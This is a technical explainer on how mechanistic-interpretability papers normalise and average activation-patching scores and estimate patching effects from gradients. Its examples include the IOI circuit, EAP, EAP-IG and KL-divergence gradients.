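A noising score of 0.1 means the behaviour is almost gone on the first scale but almost intact on the second, so readers need to know which scale a paper uses. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how Mistral and Gemma models solve small logic problems, patches in activations from a prompt that asks about a different variable. It reports a rescaled logit difference, where values closer to 1 mean a stronger effect. Most MLP layers in Gemma-2-9B scored below 0.1, which on this scale means they play little part.

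If the experimenter averages across prompts before normalising, every component's effect in a sweep is divided by the same gap, so normalising changes neither the ranking nor which heads lie two standard deviations from the mean. It matters only for comparisons between tasks, models or corruptions, and it can mislead there because the gap depends on the corruption. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3.55 and a patch adds 1 to the corrupted run's. That is 14% of the gap if the corrupted run scores −3.55, but 28% if the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names and scores 0.

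Some papers divide the patched score by the clean score without subtracting the corrupted score from either. In the four-token example, the clean, corrupted and patched runs had logit differences of 3, −3 and −1. The standard formula gives 0.33 and the shorter one gives −0.33, so the same patch looks helpful on one scale and harmful on the other. The two formulas give the same result when the corrupted run's logit difference is zero.

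### Scores outside the range

A denoising effect below 0 means the patch moved the score further from its clean value than the corruption had, which happens when the patch restores a negative component. An effect above 1 means the patched run overshot the clean one, as Conmy and colleagues' circuits did when the search dropped harmful components. In noising, a destroyed share below 0 means the patch improved the score, and a share above 1 means it did more damage than corrupting the whole prompt.

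Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a circuit that scored 3.48. They studied garden-path sentences, whose beginnings suggest the wrong grammatical structure. The opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of the next clause. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70m that influence the choice between the two continuations, and kept the 65 with the largest estimated effects.

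The circuit's effect was therefore about three and a half times the full model's. Hanna and Mueller think they probably missed many features with negative effects. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and getting close took many hundreds of features. For a second sentence type, as in "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features scored only 0.20.

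Missing negative features could well explain the 3.48, but so could the averaging. Hanna and Mueller calculated the ratio for each sentence and then took the mean, and their dataset has only 24 sentences of each type. If 23 of them scored exactly 1, a single score of about 60 would raise the mean to 3.48. The mean approaches 1 as features are added, but this fits both explanations, because adding features brings the circuit closer to the full model on every sentence, including any with a tiny denominator. Distinguishing between them would require the 24 separate scores.

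#### What clamping hides

Some software can clamp scores to the range from 0 to 1, which makes plots tidier but removes useful information about scores outside that range. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that offers clamping as an option but reports the signed value by default. The library marks a score as invalid when the metric values for the clean and corrupted runs are nearly equal or in the wrong order.

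One of their IOI circuits, in Llama-3.2-1B, shows why the sign matters. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so the circuit preferred the wrong name. Its normalised score was −0.35. Clamping this to 0 would have hidden that preference, because 0 is the score of a circuit that performs the same as the corrupted run.

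Seth and colleagues found a larger reversal in a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit scored 0.85 when the rest of the model received corrupted activations, but −2.61 when they set the rest to zero. In the second case, the circuit leaned more towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones. Clamping the score to 0 would have made it look as if the refusal behaviour had merely disappeared.

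Clamping each prompt's effect before averaging also makes noise look like a positive effect. Suppose a head has a normalised effect of 0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, but clamping replaces the negative values with 0 and raises the average to 0.1. In a sweep of 144 heads, many irrelevant ones could seem to help a little.

### Two prompts, two averages

The next example has two prompts. The gap is the clean score minus the corrupted score, and the recovered amount is the patched score minus the corrupted score.

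| | Gap | Recovered | Recovered share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3.6 | 90% | −0.4 |
| Second prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% | +0.4 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 295% | 0 |

Averaging the effects and the gaps across prompts before dividing gives 2.05/2.05, or 100%, while averaging each prompt's normalised effect gives 295%. The patched run misses the clean score by 0.4 on both prompts, but 0.4 is a tenth of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores on the first prompt and four times the gap on the second.

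The ratio of averages is also an average of the single-prompt ratios, but a weighted one. If $g_i$ is the gap on prompt $i$ and $r_i$ is the recovered share, the recovered amount is $g_i r_i$, so

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i r_i}{\sum_i g_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\right) r_i$$

Here, weighting by the gap gives the first prompt 4/4.1, or 97.6%, of the weight and the second 2.4%, whereas the average of ratios gives each 50%. Weighting by the gap makes sense if the aim is to explain the behaviour, because the second prompt shows hardly any of it.

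The difference between the two averages depends on how the shares vary with the gaps:

$$\text{average of ratios} = \text{ratio of averages} - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, g)}{\text{average gap}}$$

The average of ratios and the ratio of averages agree if every prompt has the same gap, or if the recovered share is uncorrelated with the gap. If the share tends to be higher on prompts with a small gap, the average of ratios is higher. In the example, the covariance between share and gap is about −4.0, and dividing it by the mean gap of 2.05 accounts for the full difference of 195 percentage points.

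Errors in opposite directions cancel in the ratio of averages. The 100% in the example suggests a perfect match, although the patched run was off on both prompts. Averaging the absolute errors and dividing by the average gap gives an error of 0.4/2.05, or about 20%. Reporting this next to the ratio of averages would reveal the cancellation without giving the second prompt undue weight.

### The IOI circuit, one prompt at a time

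The order of averaging matters for the best-known circuit, the IOI circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated Wang and colleagues' test of this circuit. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over prompts with unrelated names. They scored the circuit by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, without subtracting a corrupted score. Omitting that subtraction should matter little here, because a prompt with unrelated names does little to favour either answer.

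Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before calculating the percentage, and got 87%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they calculated the percentage on each prompt and then averaged. By the covariance formula, this means the circuit's percentages tended to be higher on prompts where the full model's logit difference was small.

A few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. A circuit with an ordinary logit difference of 3 reaches 20,000% on a prompt where the full model's logit difference is 0.015. The other prompts varied widely too, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They think a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, and that researchers should report the worst case as well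 as the average.

Several other choices also moved the score:

- The circuit scored higher on prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary ... John") than on prompts that name the indirect object first.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement averages. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.
- Replacing activations with those from a single unrelated prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues replaced whole components.
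- Cutting individual connections gave much higher scores than replacing whole components.
- Replacing activations at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that the circuit specifies.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The test that best matches this description gave a median well above 100%, which Miller and colleagues find concerning. They suggest that researchers who had seen such a figure instead of 87% might have trusted the circuit less and included different connections.

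The replacement values can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of characters so far are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and a circuit can leave the connection out. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection. A score of 1 therefore means that a circuit reproduces the model given whatever information the replacement values still supply.

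### Why the worst scores come from the weakest prompts

Miller and colleagues treat variation between prompts as a weakness of the circuit. In their 2026 study of variance in circuit discovery, Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is mostly harmless and that the extreme values come from how the score is calculated. They use unfaithfulness, the distance of the normalised score from 1, so an unfaithfulness of 0 is perfect, and normalised scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both give 0.2.

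A circuit built from averages over many prompts might suit some of them better than others. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, aiming for the same number of connections each time. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to choose a plural verb after phrases of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", and each circuit had about 826 connections. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20 even with its own circuit.

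The extreme scores generally came from prompts with a denominator near zero, where changing the corrupted input to the clean one hardly altered the full model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Wu and colleagues also looked at the unnormalised gap, which is the difference between the circuit's score and the full model's, and found that it tended to be larger on prompts where the model's behaviour was strong. So the circuits with extreme unfaithfulness scores were usually no further from the full model in absolute terms than the others, and often closer.

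Division by a small number is only part of Wu and colleagues' explanation. They also found that when the model's behaviour is weaker, a circuit's error shrinks proportionally less than the behaviour does, so unfaithfulness is higher. They attribute this to "selective contribution scaling". When the behaviour is stronger on one prompt than on another, most of the increase comes from the most important connections, while the many minor ones contribute about the same on both. A circuit of fixed size keeps the important connections and leaves out the minor ones, so it misses a larger share of the total on prompts where the behaviour is weak.

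The invented numbers below show both trends. The circuit contains only the important connections.

| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Important connections | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All other connections | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Full model | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Circuit | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Unnormalised gap | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.125 | 4 |

The important connections contribute nine times as much on the strong prompt as on the weak one, while the other connections contribute about the same on both. The circuit is slightly closer to the model on the weak prompt, but its unfaithfulness there is 32 times as high.

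Wu and colleagues checked these trends on subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, across many circuit sizes. The correlations usually had the expected sign, but many were not statistically significant, especially once a circuit performed well on every prompt. On the greater-than task, the unnormalised gap rose and then fell as the behaviour got stronger, so Wu and colleagues excluded the prompts with the strongest behaviour from that correlation.

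This convincingly explains percentages in the tens of thousands. It is less clear that it answers Miller and colleagues' concern, because a circuit that misses a larger share of the computation on weak prompts is a less complete account of those prompts. A tiny denominator is also unlikely to explain most of the spread in the middle half of the IOI prompts. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, a discrepancy of 50 percentage points is 1.75 logits.

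#### How to compare prompts

Wu and colleagues advise against using unfaithfulness to decide which of two prompts has the better circuit. They consider it more suitable for following how a circuit improves as it grows. To combine prompts, they recommend adding up the effects before dividing, for two reasons:

- Most search methods choose connections by their average score over all prompts. The circuit is therefore meant to explain the summed behaviour, and the ratio of sums measures how well it does so.
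- The ratio of sums gives little weight to errors on prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour. In an average of ratios, the extreme values from those prompts can drown out everything else.

Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case. The unnormalised gap in logits is better for this than the percentage, because the largest percentage mostly identifies the prompt with the smallest denominator rather than the one on which the circuit and the model differ most.

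An experimenter can also exclude prompts whose clean and corrupted scores are too close. This avoids dividing by a near-zero gap, but the result then depends on the cut-off and no longer applies to the excluded prompts. The ratio of sums needs no cut-off unless positive and negative gaps nearly cancel. That can happen if the model often prefers the wrong answer, because the gap may be negative on those prompts. Wu and colleagues found negative gaps only in very rare cases.

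### Scores that measure relative change

A relative-change score divides the effect by the starting value instead of by the gap between the two runs. This requires no separate clean score, but the starting value is often tiny.

Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues used such a score in a 2023 study of arithmetic in language models. With $p_*$ for probabilities in the corrupted run, $p_{\text{pt}}$ for those in the patched run, $r$ for the answer to the clean prompt and $r'$ for the answer to the corrupted one, it is

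$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_{\text{pt}}(r) - p_*(r)}{p_*(r)} + \frac{p_*(r') - p_{\text{pt}}(r')}{p_{\text{pt}}(r')}\right]$$

The first term is the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its value before patching, and the second is the fall in the wrong answer's probability divided by its value after patching. A rise of five percentage points makes the first term 50 if the right answer starts at 0.1%, but only 0.5 if it starts at 10%. If the wrong answer falls from 60% to 40%, the second term is 0.5.

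Zhang and Nanda applied this score to GPT-J, patching one MLP layer at a time at the last token of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. When they corrupted the prompts by replacing the two numbers, they reproduced Stolfo and colleagues' result, an extremely pronounced peak at certain layers. They attributed the peak's height to the first term, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. Because that probability was tiny, the first term was usually much larger than the second and magnified the differences between layers. The effect was much smaller with Gaussian noise, which left the right answer more likely.

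On a single prompt, the first term has the same denominator at every layer, so it rescales the plot without changing how the layers rank. Averaging over prompts is a bigger problem. In the example above, the first prompt counts a hundred times as much as the second for the same gain in probability, so a few problems on which the right answer was especially unlikely can determine the whole curve. Still, the peak was not purely an artefact, since Zhang and Nanda also found effects up to four times as concentrated with token replacement as with noise when they used probability or logit difference for addition and subtraction.

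Vig and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on gender bias, measured relative changes in a ratio of two probabilities. This is safer in one respect. The ratio $p(r)/p(r')$ equals $e^{\mathrm{LD}}$, so its relative change depends only on how much the logit difference changes:

$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{after}}}}{e^{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{before}}}} - 1 = e^{\Delta \mathrm{LD}} - 1$$

A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference scores 6.4 whatever the starting point. But the score grows exponentially, so adding 4 gives 53.6, while no patch can score below −1. If a patch adds 4 on one prompt and subtracts 4 on another, its average effect is 0 in logits, but its average relative change is about 26. Taking the logarithm of the ratio before averaging removes this distortion and gives the ordinary logit difference.

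A relative score also loses its meaning when the denominator is zero or negative. Seth and colleagues wanted to report the ratio of each circuit's score to that of a random circuit of the same size. They tested six models on two tasks, and in seven of the twelve cases the random circuit scored zero or below. They marked these cases with a symbol instead of a number, even though these were the cases where the circuits differed most clearly from the random ones. Subtracting the random circuit's score would have worked in all twelve cases.

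### One score for circuits of many sizes

Methods that rank connections by importance produce a series of circuits, from a few connections up to the full model. A score at one size can be misleading, especially on a single prompt. On the prompt with the worst unfaithfulness in Wu and colleagues' experiment, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267, but some larger ones scored around 80. The small circuit probably computed something quite different from what the model computes and happened to give a similar output on that prompt.

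Wu and colleagues therefore also report pessimistic unfaithfulness, which is the worst value at the given circuit size or any larger one. It can't get worse as the circuit grows, so a lucky match at a small size doesn't improve the score if a larger circuit does worse.

MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, combines the results from many sizes into a single number. Let $f(k)$ be the normalised score of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. The benchmark uses two summaries:

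$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The first, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The benchmark estimates both areas from a fixed set of sizes.

The table compares three hypothetical methods whose scores are constant over each half of the range. It leaves out the full model, which always scores 1.

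| Method | $f$ for smaller circuits | $f$ for larger circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Method B ranks first on the performance ratio because its smaller circuits overshoot the model, which is useful for finding the parts that do most to produce the right answer. Methods A and B tie on distance because both are off by the same amount over the same range. Method C has a performance ratio of exactly 1, but only because its smaller circuits fall short by as much as its larger ones overshoot. Its distance of 0.50 is the worst of the three.

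## Which metrics work when patching effects are estimated from gradients?

Logit difference is the safest metric for estimating patching effects from gradients, because it comes closest to changing in proportion to the activations. With probability and log-probability, the estimates can be several times too small. KL divergence from the clean run fails completely if the gradient also comes from the clean run, but averaging gradients over several inputs makes it usable.

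### One backward pass instead of thousands of patches

Nanda introduced the basic method, attribution patching, to avoid running the model once for every patch. It uses the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as each number inside the model changes. In a denoising experiment, the estimated effect of patching an activation $a$ is

$$E \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

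where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient at the corrupted run. For noising, the two activations trade places and the gradient comes from the clean run.

The experimenter runs the model forward on both prompts to save the activations, then runs one backward pass to compute the gradients for every activation. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, which Nanda describes as a 30,000-fold saving.

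Nanda recommends gradient estimates for generating hypotheses and would check the highest-scoring components with real patches. The estimates are decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to the connections between components and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. It starts from the clean run and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

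### What happens when the metric curves

A gradient approximates how the metric changes only near the run where it is computed. Suppose there are two possible answers and a single activation sets the logit difference, which is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The estimated patching effect is the metric's slope at the starting run times the full change of 6 in logit difference.

| Metric | Noising, estimated | Noising, true | Denoising, estimated | Denoising, true |
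|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | −0.27 | −0.91 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Log-probability | −0.28 | −3.00 | 5.72 | 3.00 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 2.72 | −5.43 | −2.72 |

The estimate for logit difference is exact because the metric is linear here. Probability has a slope of $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.045 at both ends, so the estimate is less than a third of the true effect. If the logit differences were 5 and −5, the estimate would be 7 percentage points and the true effect 99. Log-probability is flat only where the probability is near 1, so its estimate is about a tenth of the true effect for noising and almost twice the true effect for denoising.

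These errors don't necessarily change which components rank highest. With two possible answers, the gradient of any of these metrics on a single prompt is the gradient of the logit difference times a factor that is the same for every component, so the ranking stays the same unless that factor is zero. The factor matters when the experimenter averages over prompts, because a probability metric gives far more weight to prompts on which the right answer's probability is near 50% than to those on which it is near 0% or 100%.

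In a real model, even the logit difference changes nonlinearly with the patched activation, because later layers are nonlinear. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects of real patches and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, and they infer that EAP roughly doubles the apparent size of effects. But with a correlation this weak, the slope would be about 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread, so it is poor evidence of a general overestimate. They did find that EAP clearly overestimated the effects of some individual edges. Despite these errors, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

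*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error of attribution patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters, using log-probability as the metric. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 on IOI prompts, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th.

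Their remedy is to add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature:

$$E \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_a M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. On IOI in GPT-2, the correction lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

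Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in gradient-based estimates to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to curvature at the patched component. Log-probability adds its own curvature at the end of the network. Their main comparison uses log-probability throughout, so it can't show how much smaller the errors would be with logit difference.

### Why the gradient of KL divergence vanishes

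The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_t} = P(t) - P_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

In the clean run, $P$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the same distribution, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient with respect to every token's logit is zero. Backpropagation then produces zero gradients throughout the model, and EAP gives every edge a score of zero, however important the edge is. Syed and colleagues therefore used the task metrics, although Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for ACDC. ACDC can use KL divergence because it cuts each edge and measures the resulting divergence.

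Rounding may leave some gradients slightly above or below zero, in which case the software will still return a ranking, but a meaningless one.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, had the same problem when measuring how much each sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small affects the whole output distribution. A gradient estimate would have been zero for every feature, so Elimadi set each of the 100 highest-scoring features to zero in turn and measured the divergence directly. The average was between 0.005 and 0.011 nats, depending on the task, model and autoencoder.

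The problem arises only with gradients from the clean run. In the corrupted run of the original four-token example, the gradient of KL divergence is −0.79 for the logit of "Mary" and 0.79 for the logit of "John". Attribution patching in the denoising direction can therefore use KL divergence, although the estimate in the table above is twice the true effect. Zhang and Wang's second-order term would give a nonzero estimate at the clean run, but in the same example that estimate is only 0.81 nats, and the true effect is 2.72.

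### How EAP-IG makes KL divergence usable

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the zero gradient by adapting integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients over the blends. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

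$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $L$ is the loss. The loss is either the task metric with its sign flipped or the KL divergence. With $m = 5$, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The last gradient is still zero for KL divergence, but the other four generally aren't. In the one-activation example, their average gives an estimate of 2.17 nats, much closer to the true 2.72 than EAP's zero.

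EAP-IG in effect divides the damage from corrupting the whole input among the components, rather than simply estimating what a single patch would do. Suppose six components each contribute 1 to the drop in logit difference from 3 to −3. Noising one of them alone raises the divergence by only 0.03 nats, but EAP-IG gives each a score of 0.36, so the six scores add up to 2.17.

This removes two weaknesses that KL divergence has in ordinary noising. Small contributions no longer disappear, as they do in noising because the divergence is flat near the clean run. Helpful and harmful components also get different signs, whereas noising either kind alone raises the divergence. For example, a component that lowers the logit difference by 1 in the clean run would score −0.36. In this simplified case, EAP-IG ranks components the same way with KL divergence as with logit difference.

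Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP matched the full ranking of edges better. EAP-IG was better mainly among the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

### KL divergence or the task metric?

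Hanna and colleagues built circuits for the six tasks with EAP, EAP-IG and real patching. They ran EAP-IG and real patching with both the task metric and KL divergence. They scored every circuit by its normalised effect on the task metric, including those found with KL divergence.

| Task | Task metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | With this metric, real patching passed 0.8 while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6; there was no such gap with KL divergence |
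| Gender bias ("The nurse said that") | Logit difference | EAP and EAP-IG trailed real patching up to 500 edges, but still passed 0.8 |
| Capital to country | Logit difference | EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Subject–verb agreement | Probability difference | Of 1,000 selected edges, 970 stayed connected with KL divergence, 916 with the task metric and 807 with EAP |
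| Hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" to "gems") | Probability difference | EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges; EAP got halfway |

KL divergence had its clearest success on hypernymy, where gradient estimates using it also beat both versions of real patching. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because the circuit may score well partly by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. The lack of a gap between the gradient method and real patching on IOI is harder to interpret, because the gradient method may have done better with KL divergence or real patching may have done worse.

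A later analysis used the smallest circuit for each task that scored at least 0.85. All of these circuits came from real patching or from EAP-IG with KL divergence, and none came from EAP-IG with the task metric. This suggests that KL divergence is at least competitive with the task metric as a loss, even when circuits are scored using the task metric.

The averaging can also be much simpler. Hanna and colleagues tested a baseline that averages just the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. With KL divergence, the clean gradient would add nothing to this average, so the ranking would depend only on the corrupted gradient.

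### Saturation inside the network

Changing the metric doesn't remove flat regions that arise inside the model. EAP-IG averages gradients along a straight path between the two inputs. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) followed the gradient for one edge on an IOI prompt along this path. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths, so part of the average came from points that carried almost no information. Logit difference doesn't itself saturate, so the flat regions more likely came from attention, which has its own softmax.

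EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output toward its corrupted output. The table compares the three methods when they keep 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

| Method | IOI faithfulness | Greater-than faithfulness | Time for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
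| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

The gain on IOI is large, but it may depend on implementation details. Elimadi wrote an independent version of EAP-GP because no public code was available, and it found worse circuits than EAP-IG on both IOI and greater-than. That version used one shared path for all edges instead of a separate path for each component, and Elimadi does not rule out a bug. *CircuitKIT* (Seth et al., 2026), a software library paper, reports that EAP-GP needs about twice as much compute as EAP-IG, while the table shows nearly five times as much.

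Zhang and colleagues used only logit difference and probability difference to find and score the circuits, so their results don't show whether a better path would help KL divergence as much.

### Is it circular to search with the metric that judges the circuit?

*Beyond Patching* argues that if researchers will judge a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, EAP-IG should optimise that divergence when searching for the circuit. The paper also identifies a drawback, the loss of information about whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer. EAP-IG can preserve this information in the simple example with six components, but it is not guaranteed to do so with a full vocabulary.

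Using the same metric for the search and the final evaluation helps if the aim is to build a circuit that reproduces the model's whole output. But it is circular to use the resulting score as evidence that KL divergence finds the true mechanism, or that it is a better metric than logit difference, because the search used KL divergence to choose the circuit.

The premise holds for Khadka, who judges circuits by KL divergence, but not for many of the studies above. Hanna and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Beyond Patching* score circuits by logit difference or probability difference. These tests favor the task metric, which makes the good results of EAP-IG with KL divergence more convincing.

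*Beyond Patching* also includes a test that uses neither metric as the score. The paper ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by several methods and checked how highly each method placed the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.18. EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG scored between 0.86 and 0.89. The paper's own method, which looks for directions shared by the gradients of paraphrased prompts and needs no corrupted prompts, scored 0.69. Replacing the task metric with KL divergence therefore made little difference to finding these heads, even though the published circuit came from patching with logit difference.

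Other settings can matter far more than the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the overlap between gradient-based circuits in a Llama model as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On IOI, the circuits found by EAP-IG and by simply averaging the clean and corrupted gradients had an overlap of only 0.071. Circuits found with different losses could differ this much because of other settings, so a fair comparison of losses has to keep the gradient method, the replacement activations and the averaging over prompts the same.
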